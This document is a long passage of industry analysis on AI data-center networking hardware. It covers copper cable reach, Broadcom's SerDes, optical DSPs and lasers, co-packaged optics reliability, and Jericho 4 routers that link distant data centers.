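*Proposed Copper Cable Objective for 400G per lane* (Kochuparambil and Weaver, 2026) gives the IEEE figures up to 200 gigabits. Marvell's figures come from its chief executive, Matt Murphy, in DataCentreNews UK's *Marvell targets AI connectivity bottleneck with NVIDIA boost* (2026). He says each doubling of bandwidth halves the distance.

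The two columns measure different things, because an IEEE objective is a length the standard should at least support, while Murphy was describing a practical maximum. Marvell's *Powering AI with 224G LR SerDes and Co-Packaged Copper* reports a 224-gigabit SerDes driving a 2.5-meter cable, but with co-packaged copper. For ordinary passive cable, *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) puts the limit at just under 1 meter. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) gives about 1 meter at 224 gigabits and projects only tens of centimeters at 448 gigabits.

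### How many accelerators a copper cable can reach

Kochuparambil of Cisco and Weaver of Arista argue that 1 meter is the shortest useful cable length. One of their example racks is 2.3 meters tall and 0.6 meters wide. From a switch in the middle, a 1-meter cable reaches most of the way to the top or bottom, or across to the middle of the next rack. Thick cables can't turn sharp corners, so the bends use up some of the length.

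One-meter cables therefore limit the scale-up network to about one rack. Reaching every corner of the racks on either side would take roughly 2 meters of cable, with 1.1 meters for the vertical distance, 0.6 for the horizontal and the rest for bends. At 72 accelerators per rack, the longer cables would let the network grow from 72 accelerators to about 216.

A single tier of Tomahawk 6 chips can connect 512 accelerators, which would fill about seven racks at that density, so copper's reach limits the size of the group well before the number of ports does. Builders can pack accelerators more tightly, but they then have to deliver more power to each rack and remove more heat from it.

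Retimers are another way to extend copper's reach. According to *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter*, they extend it to 3 meters at 200 gigabits but use 1.1 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per bit. Xu and colleagues point out that retimers also add delay.

### Tan's case for copper

In March, Tan argued that customers could stay on direct-attach copper with 200-gigabit lanes and probably also with 400-gigabit lanes in 2028. He said copper costs less than optics, uses less power and adds less delay.

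The power claim depends heavily on which optics he had in mind. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* treats optics at 5 picojoules per bit as roughly equal to passive copper and calculates the power for an accelerator with 14.4 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth. The table extends that calculation to a single 800-gigabit link and to a rack of 72 accelerators:

| Type of link | Energy per bit | One 800-gigabit link | One accelerator | 72 accelerators |
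|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive copper, or very efficient optics | 5 picojoules | 4 watts | 72 watts | 5.2 kilowatts |
| Copper with retiming | 6.1 picojoules | 4.9 watts | 88 watts | 6.3 kilowatts |
| Less efficient optics | 20 picojoules | 16 watts | 288 watts | 20.7 kilowatts |

A passive cable uses no power of its own, so the copper figure covers the circuits at its ends. Copper saves more than 15 kilowatts per rack compared with optics that use 20 picojoules per bit, and the owner could use that power for computing, but it saves nothing compared with the most efficient optics. Tan's power argument is therefore strong for conventional optical links but might not hold for new designs that place the optics next to the chip.

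The cost argument is harder to test because few companies publish what they pay for cables. Gherghescu and colleagues estimate that the optical links in a network with 2.4 million links between switches would cost $5 billion, which works out to about $2,100 per link. An accelerator with 14.4 terabits per second of scale-up bandwidth needs 18 links of 800 gigabits per second. At that price, those links would cost about $38,000 per accelerator, or $2.7 million for a rack of 72. Optics made for short distances should be cheaper, but a rack has so many links that the total would be high even at a much lower price.

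Lower delay is probably the least important of the three advantages Tan cites. Signals take about 5 nanoseconds to travel a meter in either copper or glass fiber, so any difference comes from the circuits at the ends. An optical link that cleans up the signal adds delay that a passive copper cable doesn't, but a copper link with retimers also adds delay.

Reliability is another reason to use copper. Xu and colleagues cite failure rates for active optical cables that are up to 100 times those of short passive copper cables. In a densely connected rack, an unreliable link can cause packet loss and spread traffic unevenly over the remaining links. The lasers in optical cables are a particular weakness because they are sensitive to heat.

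### Will copper last until 2028 and beyond?

With 400-gigabit lanes, customers could double the bandwidth inside a rack without adding cables. Nvidia's GB200 rack has 72 GPUs, each with 36 lanes in each direction, so it needs 5,184 cables, which matches Nvidia's figure of more than 5,000. Doubling the bandwidth at the same lane speed would take 10,368. The drawback of 400-gigabit lanes is that each cable would have to carry a signal that fades faster.

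In June 2026, Murphy said that copper would no longer be able to link everything in a rack at that speed. Marvell sells optical products and has bought the optical-interconnect company Celestial AI, so it would benefit from an early switch to optics. But *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* gives an even shorter reach for copper, and *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* also concludes that the scale-up network needs optics.

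The view of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, is closer to Tan's. At the event where Murphy spoke, Huang recommended scaling up with copper "as much and as long as you can" and using optics after that. He didn't say at what lane speed the switch to optics would happen.

The standards group has kept 400-gigabit copper as a goal, and in June 2026 its study group approved an objective of at least 1 meter (IEEE 802.3 (2026)). Engineers from Google, Microsoft, AMD and Cisco were among the proposal's supporters, so the interest goes well beyond Broadcom. Kochuparambil and Weaver said work was already under way to reach 1 meter with passive cable, with better connectors and a different modulation among the possible tools. They also expected connections inside the rack to shift toward optics over time. The approval shows that many engineers consider the distance useful and achievable, but they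 still have to design links that meet it.

The standard will come too late for Tan's date. *400 Gbps per lane Signaling Study Group Closing Report* (Lusted, 2026) gives September 2028 for the start of the final round of ballots and September 2029 for completion. Broadcom needn't wait for it. Tomahawk 6 began shipping in volume in March 2026, and the standard for its 200-gigabit lanes was still going through ballots that August (D'Ambrosia, 2026). Early 400-gigabit products would carry more risk for customers who want to combine equipment from several makers, but that risk would matter less inside a rack where Broadcom supplies the circuits at both ends.

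Copper may also face a new competitor before then. *Mosaic* (Benyahya, Gomez Diaz and colleagues, 2025) describes an optical link that replaces lasers with microLEDs, tiny light sources from display technology, and spreads the data over hundreds of slow channels. For example, a 20-by-20 array at 2 gigabits per second per channel carries 800 gigabits per second, according to Microsoft's *Breaking the networking wall in AI infrastructure*. The slow channels need simpler electronics, and the light can travel up to 50 meters.

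Tom's Hardware reports that Microsoft expects to commercialize the cables by late 2027, and that they would use up to 68% less power than conventional optical links and fail far less often. With the full 68% saving, a 16-watt link would use about 5 watts, nearly the same as copper with retiming. If the cables perform that well in data centers, copper would lose most of its advantage in power and reliability, though perhaps not in cost.

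Tan's forecast looks sound for 200-gigabit lanes in networks that fit in one rack. It is plausible for 400-gigabit lanes, but depends on co-packaged copper or something similar and on racks that keep the cables to about a meter. The larger risk is that customers will want scale-up groups that span several racks, which would need optics for some links even if copper still worked inside each rack.

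Broadcom earns money from both copper and optical links. It sells lasers and signal processors for optical links, and for copper links it mainly sells the chips at each end. If customers keep using copper for longer, some of Broadcom's optical sales would be delayed, but its SerDes would become more valuable because a better SerDes can recover a weaker signal.

### Where the SerDes revenue goes

Broadcom sells SerDes mostly as parts of other chips. A Tomahawk 6 has 512 or 1,024 of them, depending on the version. XPUs need them too, and they are also in the company's retimers, network interface cards and optical signal processors. In September, Tan listed "industry-leading SerDes" first among the design technologies behind Broadcom's partnership with Google, according to Statementdog.

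Broadcom doesn't publish a revenue figure for SerDes or list it as a category of AI product. It presumably counts the revenue with that of the chip containing the SerDes, so a SerDes in a switch would count as networking, while the same circuit in an XPU would count as part of the accelerator. If Broadcom supplies both the XPU and the switches it connects to, only half of the SerDes on those links would count as networking.

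Google's TPUs are a more extreme case because their scale-up network has no packet switches, so nearly all the SerDes on its links would count as XPU revenue. Broadcom could therefore earn a lot from its skill in moving data between chips that isn't counted in its networking share.

This makes Tan's March remark about SerDes orders hard to interpret. He cited the orders as a reason for networking growth but didn't say how many were for switches and how many for XPUs. Orders for XPUs would raise AI revenue while lowering networking's share of it.

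Like Broadcom, Marvell has its own fast SerDes, and Synopsys licenses SerDes designs that other chipmakers can build into their products. Marvell expects the next gains in switch chips to depend on faster SerDes and better packaging, according to *Marvell says SerDes and packaging are key hurdles in switch chip development* (Liu, 2026).

### PCI Express switches

PCI Express is the standard connection between a server's main processor and its accelerators, storage drives and network interface cards. A processor has a limited number of PCI Express lanes, so a server with many accelerators needs a switch to share them. The switch also lets two devices, such as an accelerator and a network card, exchange data without sending it through the processor.

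Faster networks increase the need for new PCI Express chips. A lane of PCI Express 6.0 carries 64 gigabits per second, so the usual 16-lane slot carries 1,024 gigabits each way, enough for an 800-gigabit network card. The previous generation carried half as much, too little to run such a card at full speed.

Some builders also use PCI Express to connect accelerators to each other, but its slower lanes are a disadvantage in the largest scale-up networks. Matching the 7.2 terabits per second of a GB200 GPU would take 113 lanes of PCI Express 6.0 instead of 36 lanes at 200 gigabits per second.

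Tan calls the PCI Express switching business "scaling in" and said in September that Broadcom had led in every generation of it. In June he had also linked the switches to scale-up, saying that Broadcom's SerDes drove co-packaged copper with both Ethernet and PCI Express switches, according to MarketBeat. He gave no sales figures or market share either time. Since the annual report puts these switches under servers and storage, outsiders can't tell how much they add to AI networking revenue.

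Astera Labs is the most visibly growing competitor, and its Scorpio family includes PCI Express switches. Marvell entered the market by buying XConn, which designs PCI Express switches. DataCentreNews UK lists the purchase as one of several acquisitions. Broadcom now competes with Marvell in Ethernet switches, SerDes and PCI Express.

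## Optical links: signal processors, lasers and co-packaged optics

Copper cables reach only a meter or two, so most links between racks use optical fiber, with a transceiver at each end. Broadcom sells digital signal processors (DSPs) and lasers to companies such as Eoptolink, which assemble the transceivers.

### One bit's path between two switches

A 1.6-terabit transceiver has eight lanes of 200 gigabits in each direction. According to Patel, Nishball and Xie (2026) in *Co-Packaged Optics (CPO) Book*, the hardest part of the trip for the signal comes before it reaches the fiber. A bit that leaves a Tomahawk 6 takes this path:

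1. A SerDes on the switch chip sends the bit, paired with another, as one of four voltage levels. The signal travels 15 to 30 centimeters to the front panel, where the transceiver plugs in, and arrives weak and blurred.
2. The transceiver's DSP works out the original bits and produces a clean signal with fresh timing.
3. A driver circuit uses this signal to set the light to one of four brightness levels.
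4. The light travels through the fiber to the other switch.
5. In the second transceiver, a photodiode turns the light into a tiny current, and an amplifier turns the current into a voltage.
6. That transceiver's DSP cleans up the signal again and passes it to a SerDes on the second switch chip.

One DSP serves all eight lanes. In the module design for Marvell's competing DSP, it sits among eight lasers, eight photodiodes and their amplifiers.

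Broadcom (2025) announced its Sian3 DSP for these modules in March 2025. The chip adds less than 75 nanoseconds of latency across the sending and receiving sides combined, about the time light takes to cross 15 meters of fiber. A 1.6-terabit module with Sian3 uses less than 23 watts. Patel and colleagues estimate that the DSP typically accounts for about half of a module's power.

Broadcom makes three types of laser for optical links:

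- An electro-absorption modulated laser (EML) shines steadily, and a modulator on the same chip absorbs more or less of the light as the voltage changes. Each lane needs its own EML, so a 1.6-terabit module needs eight.
- A continuous-wave (CW) laser only supplies steady light. A separate silicon chip divides the light among several lanes and puts the data onto each one, an approach called silicon photonics.
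- A vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser (VCSEL) shines upward from the surface of its chip, and the driver varies the brightness of the laser itself. VCSELs suit short, inexpensive links.

EMLs and CW lasers work with single-mode fiber, whose core is so narrow that light can take only one path. VCSELs use multi-mode fiber, whose wider core lets light take several paths of slightly different lengths, so the signal blurs with distance.

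Nearly all 1.6-terabit modules now use silicon photonics, according to Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026). CW lasers are therefore the most important of the three at that speed.

### How many transceivers each accelerator needs

In a full-bandwidth network with L tiers, each accelerator needs one link to its first switch and the equivalent of L − 1 links between switches. If all of them are optical, every link has a transceiver at both ends. The network card usually has an 800-gigabit module, while on the switch a 1.6-terabit module can serve two 800-gigabit ports. One end of the L links is at the network card and the other 2L − 1 are at switches, so:

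**Transceivers per accelerator = 1 + (2L − 1)/2**

| Tiers | 800-gigabit modules per accelerator | 1.6-terabit modules per accelerator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

Patel and colleagues find the same ratio for a two-tier cluster of 18,432 Nvidia GPUs, which needs 18,432 modules of 800 gigabits and 27,648 of 1.6 terabits. The DSPs in those modules alone would use about 480 kilowatts, or 26 watts per GPU.

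As with switch chips, the number of transceivers per accelerator stays the same until the network needs another tier. For 131,072 accelerators, a third tier adds 131,072 modules of 1.6 terabits. At $1,000 each, the price Patel and colleagues assume for a generic module, they would cost $131 million. The third tier increases the number of transceivers by 40% if every link is optical. If the accelerators are close enough to their first switches to use copper, only the links between switches need transceivers, and the third tier doubles the number.

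Cignal AI expects more than 10 million 1.6-terabit modules to ship in 2026. That would be enough for about 6.7 million accelerators in two-tier networks or 4 million in three-tier networks.

But DSPs probably account for a fairly small part of Broadcom's networking revenue. Cignal AI puts revenue from all data center optical components at $7.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and Patel and colleagues estimate that the DSP makes up 20% to 30% of the cost of materials in a typical transceiver. Even if materials accounted for the full price, all suppliers together would have earned at most $2.3 billion from DSPs. If Broadcom made half of those sales, they would be just over a quarter of the roughly $4.3 billion in AI networking revenue it earned from February to April. Unless Broadcom has nearly the whole DSP market, most of its networking revenue comes from switch chips, lasers and other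 products.

### Was Broadcom alone in 1.6-terabit DSPs?

Tan said in March 2026 that Broadcom was the only company with DSPs for 1.6-terabit transceivers. Eight days later, Marvell (2026) announced that its 1.6-terabit DSP, Ara, was "shipping in mass volume" to customers around the world.

Marvell introduced its first 1.6-terabit DSP, Nova, in 2023 and followed it with Ara in December 2024 (Marvell, 2024), three months before Broadcom announced Sian3. According to MarketBeat, Marvell's chief executive, Matt Murphy, said its 1.6-terabit products had entered production in the second half of fiscal 2026, roughly August 2025 to January 2026. Broadcom had planned to increase production of Sian3 in the third quarter of 2025, so the two companies reached volume at about the same time. The market was just beginning to grow, and Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Surpasses $19B in 2025*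 (2026) puts most of 2025's 1.6-terabit shipments in the fourth quarter.

Tan's statement was therefore wrong if he meant all 1.6-terabit DSPs, but it would be easier to defend for the next generation. On March 11, Broadcom (2026) announced Taurus, which it called the industry's first DSP with 400-gigabit optical lanes. Taurus takes in data over eight 200-gigabit electrical lanes and sends it out over four optical lanes, so a module needs half as many lasers or modulators. But Broadcom was only sending out samples of Taurus at the time, and samples bring in little revenue.

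*Broadcom's DSP Launch Intensifies the AI Optics Race with Marvell* (Burke, 2026) describes the two companies as direct competitors in this market. Marvell began sampling four more 1.6-terabit DSPs in the first quarter of 2026. By September, Tan was making a weaker claim, calling Broadcom "the leader in leading-edge optical DSPs", according to Statementdog's transcript.

DSP sales are still growing, but Broadcom will have to share that growth with a competitor and may have to compete on price. Broadcom's announcement quotes a forecast by Vladimir Kozlov of LightCounting that suppliers will ship more than 100 million transceivers of 1.6 and 3.2 terabits over five years, almost half of them with 400-gigabit optics.

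### The laser shortage

Transceiver makers can't use more DSPs unless they have enough lasers. EMLs and CW lasers are made of indium phosphide, a compound that, unlike silicon, emits light efficiently. In 2025, demand exceeded capacity by about 30% at Lumentum, the leading supplier of these lasers, according to TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026). Lumentum had to ration its lasers among its most important customers.

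The shortage gives module makers a reason to choose silicon photonics. If all 10 million of the 1.6-terabit modules expected in 2026 used EMLs, they would need 80 million lasers. Silicon photonics modules would need only 20 million CW lasers if each laser supplied four lanes, although each laser would have to be more powerful.

On the September earnings call, Tan said that demand for lasers was rapidly outgrowing the industry's supply. Kawwas said that Broadcom was more than tripling its laser factories year over year, including its indium phosphide factories in the US and Singapore, and planned further significant increases over the next two years. Broadcom expected its capital spending to rise from $532 million to $1.4 billion in the following quarter, partly for laser production and partly for a factory in Singapore for the substrates on which it mounts chips.

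Broadcom has more control over its laser supply than over its supply of switch chips and DSPs because it owns laser factories. In March, Natarajan Ramachandran, a product marketing director at Broadcom, said the chip manufacturer TSMC was reaching its capacity limits, according to Reuters' *TSMC Capacity a Major Bottleneck for AI Buildout Says Broadcom* (2026).

Tripling the factories will triple output only if Broadcom can get enough material. China produced about 69% of the world's refined indium in 2025 and requires permits to export it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lumentum CEO says the indium phosphide shortage will become worse than memory*. Tongmei, a Chinese maker of indium phosphide wafers, had to wait for permits that year before resuming exports.

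Competitors are expanding too. Coherent has begun enlarging its indium phosphide plant in Texas, according to NVIDIA's *Coherent Breaks Ground on Expanded Texas Facility, Scaling AI's Optical Backbone*. If several suppliers finish their new factories at about the same time, the shortage could end quickly and laser prices could fall. Until then, the extra lasers should help Broadcom sell more DSPs as well as more lasers, since each module needs both.

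### What co-packaged optics removes

Much of a transceiver DSP's work is correcting signal degradation that occurs between the switch chip and the front panel. Co-packaged optics (CPO) avoids most of that degradation by moving the optical parts into the switch chip's package. The electrical signal travels only tens of millimeters to an optical engine, a small assembly with the modulators, photodiodes and amplifiers. The link no longer needs a separate DSP, and the switch chip can use simpler SerDes with a shorter reach.

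The lasers usually stay outside the package, away from the chip's heat, in plug-in modules that send light to the optical engines through fiber.

Meta measured the power savings from co-packaged optics on Broadcom's Bailly, a switch with a Tomahawk 5 chip and eight optical engines. The optics used 5.4 watts per 800-gigabit port, against about 15 watts for a plug-in transceiver. On a 64-port switch, that saves about 614 watts, more than the Tomahawk 5 chip uses.

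The savings look much smaller for a whole cluster, because the accelerators use most of the power. Patel and colleagues estimate that in a three-tier cluster of Nvidia GB300 racks, CPO would cut the network's power by 23% but total power by only 2%. Nvidia's largest CPO switches have enough ports to remove a tier, which would raise the savings to 48% of the network's power and 4% of the total.

CPO also cuts the cost of the whole cluster by an estimated 3%, or 7% if it removes a network tier. The optical engines and lasers for a 144-port Nvidia switch cost $35,000 to $40,000, about half as much as the transceivers they replace. But if the switch maker adds its usual profit margin, the customer could pay $80,000 to $90,000, more than for the transceivers. The customer also loses bargaining power, since many companies sell transceivers but only a few sell CPO switches.

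Linear pluggable optics is a compromise that keeps the plug-in module but removes the DSP, so the switch chip's SerDes has to drive the optical parts directly across the long electrical path. It would cut transceiver power by 36% in the same three-tier cluster, but few customers have adopted it.

### What happens when a part fails

When a plug-in transceiver fails, a technician can replace it in minutes while the rest of the switch keeps working. A failed laser module in a CPO switch is also easy to replace, but an optical engine is harder to replace because it is inside the package. Each of Bailly's eight engines carries 6.4 terabits per second, equal to eight 800-gigabit ports. Replacing one may mean replacing the whole switch and disconnecting all 64 ports.

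Drew Alduino of Meta raised this concern at an industry meeting, asking, "If a CPO port fails, do I lose a switch node?", Converge Digest reported. Near Margalit, who runs Broadcom's optical systems business, has a partial answer. In a network that connects about 1,000 XPUs through 128 switches, losing one switch removes less than 1% of the capacity, according to Converge Digest's report of his talk. The XPUs can keep running slightly slower if the software quickly moves traffic to the other switches.

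CPO may also prevent many failures, because it has fewer parts and connectors and the factory tests the complete switch before shipping it. Patel and colleagues report that 80% of the transceivers that customers return after a link failure have no detectable fault. Those links may have failed because of dirt, a poor connection or a mismatch between the switch and the module, and factory assembly should make such problems less common.

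### Meta's reliability tests

Meta tested 15 Bailly switches in a laboratory at high temperature. It measured running time in port-hours, where one port-hour is one 400-gigabit port running for one hour. Each switch has the equivalent of 128 such ports, so it accumulates 3,072 port-hours a day.

On October 1, 2025, Broadcom (2025) announced that the switches had run for one million port-hours without a link flap, a brief loss of connection. Fifteen switches reach that total in only about 22 days. At a conference the day before, Meta had presented results covering 15 million port-hours, or about 325 days. In those results, CPO had a mean time between failures of 2.6 million hours, compared with 500,000 to one million hours for plug-in transceivers.

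The CPO figure implies only about six failures. If failures happen at random, six are consistent with a true average anywhere from about 1.1 million to 6.8 million hours. Even the low end is slightly better than the best figure for transceivers, so CPO is probably more reliable, but how much more is uncertain.

In a two-tier network for 131,072 accelerators, CPO would reduce failures from about 34 a day to about seven. The switches in such a network have the equivalent of 786,432 ports at 400 gigabits per second. The higher figure assumes that transceivers average 550,000 hours between failures, as they do in Meta's own data centers.

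Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the seven disable a whole switch. If all other failures, with either technology, disconnect one 800-gigabit port, CPO would disconnect fewer ports as long as no more than about 6% of its failures disconnected all 64 ports of a switch. Patel and colleagues cite a rate of 0.06% for failures that technicians can't repair on site, but longer repair times would still be a disadvantage of CPO.

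By March 2026, Meta had reported more than 50 million device-hours on a second set of CPO systems. These systems again appeared more reliable than plug-in modules, but Alduino said Meta needed longer tests to establish a firm failure rate, according to Converge Digest.

The results may not apply fully to newer switches. Bailly uses 100-gigabit lanes, and Patel and colleagues say its packaging method can't support faster ones. Broadcom is moving to a TSMC process called COUPE for later products. The results also may not apply fully to working data centers, which have more dust and less steady temperatures than a laboratory.

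### Nvidia's push and Broadcom's patience

Broadcom was the first company to ship CPO switches for production use, although in very small numbers. Tan has not rushed to promote the technology and said it would come "in its time". He prefers copper inside the rack, and Broadcom already has a profitable business in parts for the plug-in transceivers used between racks.

Nvidia has pushed CPO harder. Jensen Huang presented the company's first CPO switches in March 2025 and cited the power used by transceivers as a main reason for them. In August 2026, Nvidia announced full production of its Spectrum-X Ethernet models, according to 张 in *英伟达CPO交换机全面量产，AI数据中心迈入“硅光时代”！*. The larger model combines four switch chips and has 512 ports of 800 gigabits. Nvidia says its CPO design needs 75% fewer lasers than plug-in transceivers and runs ten times as long between failures. The claimed reliability gain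 is about twice what Meta found for Broadcom's switch.

The two companies disagree less about the scale-up network. Patel and colleagues expect Nvidia to keep using copper there through 2027 and probably 2028, even though they consider scale-up the best long-term use for CPO. Optical links would let a scale-up group span many racks. For now, Nvidia's scale-out switches give manufacturers practice and produce reliability data.

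In July 2026, Broadcom was still shipping Bailly only in limited quantities, while Nvidia had begun shipping Spectrum-X CPO switches to selected partners, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in Telecompaper's *Nvidia and Broadcom ramp up CPO switch production*. TrendForce expects the CPO market to expand in 2027 and 2028, but few suppliers can make optical engines in volume, and CPO competes with AI accelerators for advanced packaging, 许 reported in *TrendForce：英伟达、博通CPO交换机展开小量出货，光引擎良率、先进封装产能成关键因素*.

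In November, the cloud company Lambda announced that it had connected more than 10,000 Nvidia GPUs in Quebec with CPO switches. The companies call it the first large-scale CPO deployment running production AI work (Rojas, 2026, *Lambda connects 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs with NVIDIA photonics switches*). Each switch has 144 ports, so a full two-tier network would connect 10,368 GPUs with 216 switches. If Lambda built it that way, with 800 gigabits per port, the cluster will produce 50 million port-hours in about five weeks. Normal operation could therefore soon provide more evidence than all of Meta's tests.

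Cignal AI still expects only modest CPO deployment in 2026, then growth to tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. Broadcom's CPO version of Tomahawk 6 will contribute little before 2027, when Micas plans to release a switch that uses it.

CPO could increase Broadcom's revenue from each of its own switches. A 102.4-terabit switch would need 32 optical engines of 3.2 terabits each. They would be worth about $32,000 at $1,000 each, which is what Patel and colleagues estimate for Nvidia's engines. The DSPs in the 64 plug-in modules they replace would cost at most about $19,000, and Broadcom has to compete with Marvell to supply those. Nvidia's CPO switches are more of a threat to Broadcom because they have no plug-in transceivers on the switch side, so they don't need a Broadcom DSP there. Lumentum and TFC supply their laser components.

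## Jericho 4: joining data centers into one cluster

The optical links that join racks can also join whole data centers, but the longer distance requires a different kind of chip. On August 4, 2025, Broadcom (2025) announced Jericho 4, its router chip for the scale-across network, which it designed for distances of 100 kilometers or more.

### Why operators split a cluster

Broadcom says a single facility has a power supply of tens to hundreds of megawatts. Meta is building Prometheus, a one-gigawatt cluster that will span several buildings in one region, according to the company's *Building Prometheus* (2026). A gigawatt would take seven sites the size of the 150-megawatt GB200 site described earlier.

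To gather enough power in one place for a cluster of 129,000 H100 GPUs, Meta emptied five adjacent production data centers, moved their work elsewhere and dug new trenches for fiber, Converge Digest reported. Few companies have five adjacent data centers. Meta itself now plans to spread AI work over regions hundreds of kilometers apart, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*. Besides limited power, *CrossPipe* (2025) gives outages as a reason to split work across sites, since a failure at one very large site affects more machines.

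According to The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4*, Broadcom suggests building a cluster of a million accelerators from four data centers of 250,000 each, using Tomahawk 6 inside each data center and Jericho 4 to link them.

### One millisecond of data on the way

Light takes 5 microseconds to cross a kilometer of fiber. A signal and its reply therefore take 1 millisecond over 100 kilometers, 1,250 times as long as a round trip through Tomahawk Ultra inside a rack.

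Suppose router A is sending data to router B, 100 kilometers away, and the network beyond B becomes congested. B's memory starts to fill, so B uses priority flow control to tell A to stop:

1. The stop signal takes half a millisecond to reach A, which keeps sending at full speed in the meantime.
2. When A stops, the fiber still holds everything A sent during the previous half millisecond.
3. B therefore receives a full millisecond of data after sending the signal. It has to store all of it or drop packets.

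**Buffer needed = bandwidth × round-trip time**

A chip receiving 51.2 terabits per second takes in 6.4 gigabytes each millisecond. Tomahawk 6 can buffer 267 megabytes, about 4% of that.

If one packet were dropped on an 800-gigabit link between data centers, a sender with simple RDMA hardware would have to resend about 100 megabytes, compared with 80 kilobytes inside a rack.

The figure of 6.4 gigabytes is probably too high for a single Jericho 4. The Next Platform reports that a network of 4,500 of the chips provides 36,000 ports of 3.2 terabits each. That makes eight ports per chip, or 25.6 terabits per second. The rest of the chip's 51.2 terabits apparently goes to links inside the router. Each chip would then need 3.2 gigabytes of buffer, or less if some of its cables are short. But even one 3.2-terabit port with a 100-kilometer cable needs 400 megabytes, more than the entire buffer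 of a Tomahawk 6.

### External memory

Jericho chips have a small buffer on the chip and a much larger one in external memory. For the larger buffer, Jericho 4 uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory chips. Broadcom has not published its capacity, but older chips give an idea of the scale. Jericho 2 has 8 gigabytes for 4.8 terabits per second of traffic, according to Broadcom's *Integrated Packet Processor Traffic Manager and Fabric Interface Single Chip Device*. Arista, which builds routers with Jericho 3, lists 128 megabytes on the chip and 16 gigabytes outside it. Two of those chips serve 36 ports of 800 gigabits per second, so each handles 14.4 terabits per second.

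The table shows how long each chip could store data arriving at full speed on every port, and the longest cable for which that would be enough:

| Chip | Bandwidth of outside ports | Buffer | Time to fill | Longest cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk 6 | 102.4 terabits per second | 267 megabytes | 21 microseconds | 2.1 kilometers |
| Tomahawk 5 | 51.2 terabits per second | 165 megabytes | 26 microseconds | 2.6 kilometers |
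| Jericho 3 | 14.4 terabits per second | 16 gigabytes | 8.9 milliseconds | 890 kilometers |
| Jericho 2 | 4.8 terabits per second | 8 gigabytes | 13 milliseconds | 1,300 kilometers |

The real limits are lower because a chip also needs memory for ordinary queues. Tomahawk's buffer is still adequate for links between neighboring buildings, but it is far too small for links between cities unless only a few ports have long cables. Jericho's larger buffer comes at the expense of bandwidth, and a Jericho 3 handles about a quarter as much outside traffic as a Tomahawk 5.

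If the chip wrote every packet to external memory and read it back, traffic of 25.6 terabits (3.2 terabytes) per second would use 6.4 terabytes per second of that memory's bandwidth. Arista's Jericho 3 routers therefore keep packets for uncongested ports on the chip and move a queue to external memory only when congestion lasts.

The deep buffer also protects the data center next to the router. Without the buffer, the router would have to send stop signals to the local switches, and these would delay traffic that never leaves the building. Hertz (2025) reports in *Broadcom Reveals Ethernet Fabric Router IC for Distributed AI Computing* that Jericho 4 can absorb the congestion instead.

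### Scheduled delivery

Broadcom's Jericho line began with Dune Networks, a chip designer that Broadcom bought in 2009 for $178 million. Large routers contain many chips, and Jericho's way of moving packets between them comes from that kind of machine. TechInsights' *Broadcom Retargets Jericho at AI Clusters* describes how Broadcom adapted the method to whole networks of separate switches. In Arista's Jericho 3 router, it works as follows:

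1. A packet arrives, and the input chip looks up its output port. The packet waits in the input chip's memory, in a queue reserved for that output.
2. The input chip asks the output chip for permission to send.
3. The output chip grants credits to all the waiting inputs in turn, no faster than its port can transmit.
4. The input chip cuts the packet into cells of equal size and spreads them over every path through the router's internal switches. Broadcom calls its chips for this job Ramon.
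5. The output chip puts the packet back together and sends it.

Data crosses the router only when the output has room, so a busy port doesn't hold up packets bound for idle ones. The cells also spread evenly across every internal path, which avoids the imbalance that hashing causes.

The credits in this design circulate within the router, so a request and its answer travel only a short distance. Meta uses deep buffers with priority flow control for the long cables between its regions.

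### Bundled ports and encryption

A router usually has many parallel links to another site and hashes each flow to choose its link. If four 800-gigabit flows arrive for four 800-gigabit links, some often land on the same link, leaving about a third of the capacity idle on average.

Jericho 4 can combine four such links into one 3.2-terabit HyperPort. The load-balancing software treats it as a single port, so in this example the four flows fill it completely and it carries 46% more data than the separate links. Broadcom advertises a gain of up to 70%, which implies that the separate links were running at no more than 59% of their capacity. HyperPort uses ordinary Ethernet packets but is not yet an industry standard, so an operator would presumably need Jericho 4 at both ends of the cable, which would help Broadcom sell chips in pairs.

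Data sent between sites also leaves the operator's buildings. Jericho 4 can encrypt every port at full speed with MACsec, a standard that protects everything after a packet's first addresses as the packet crosses a single link. MACsec suits fiber that only the operator uses. If the route passes through another company's equipment, Arista recommends IPsec instead, which its own Jericho 3 routers also support.

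### Nvidia's case against deep buffers

Nvidia announced a competing product, Spectrum-XGS, in August 2025. It runs new software on the same switches and network cards as Nvidia's scale-out network. When two machines open a connection, the network checks whether they are in the same data center and adjusts the sending rate and choice of paths to suit the distance between them.

Nvidia's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* argues that deep buffers suit telecom companies but harm AI work, because packets may wait in a full buffer for a long and unpredictable time. Under Arista's default settings, the queue for one 800-gigabit port can grow to 2 gigabytes, which takes 20 milliseconds to send. That is 20 times the round-trip time over 100 kilometers, and a serious delay for accelerators working in step.

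But a deep buffer causes such a wait only when more data arrives than the port can send. With a shallow buffer, the same data would wait at the sender or be lost. Better software can make congestion less frequent, but it can't stop the millisecond of data already in the fiber. An operator without deep buffers therefore has to keep some capacity free or accept occasional losses.

In Nvidia's own test over 10 kilometers, Spectrum-XGS achieved up to 1.9 times the all-reduce bandwidth of "off-the-shelf Ethernet". Nvidia doesn't identify the equipment it compared, and the distance was a tenth of what Broadcom advertises for Jericho 4. The test is evidence that adjusting to distance helps, but it doesn't show which design works better between cities. The cloud company CoreWeave planned to be among the first users of Spectrum-XGS, according to insideHPC's *The AI Superfactory* (2025).

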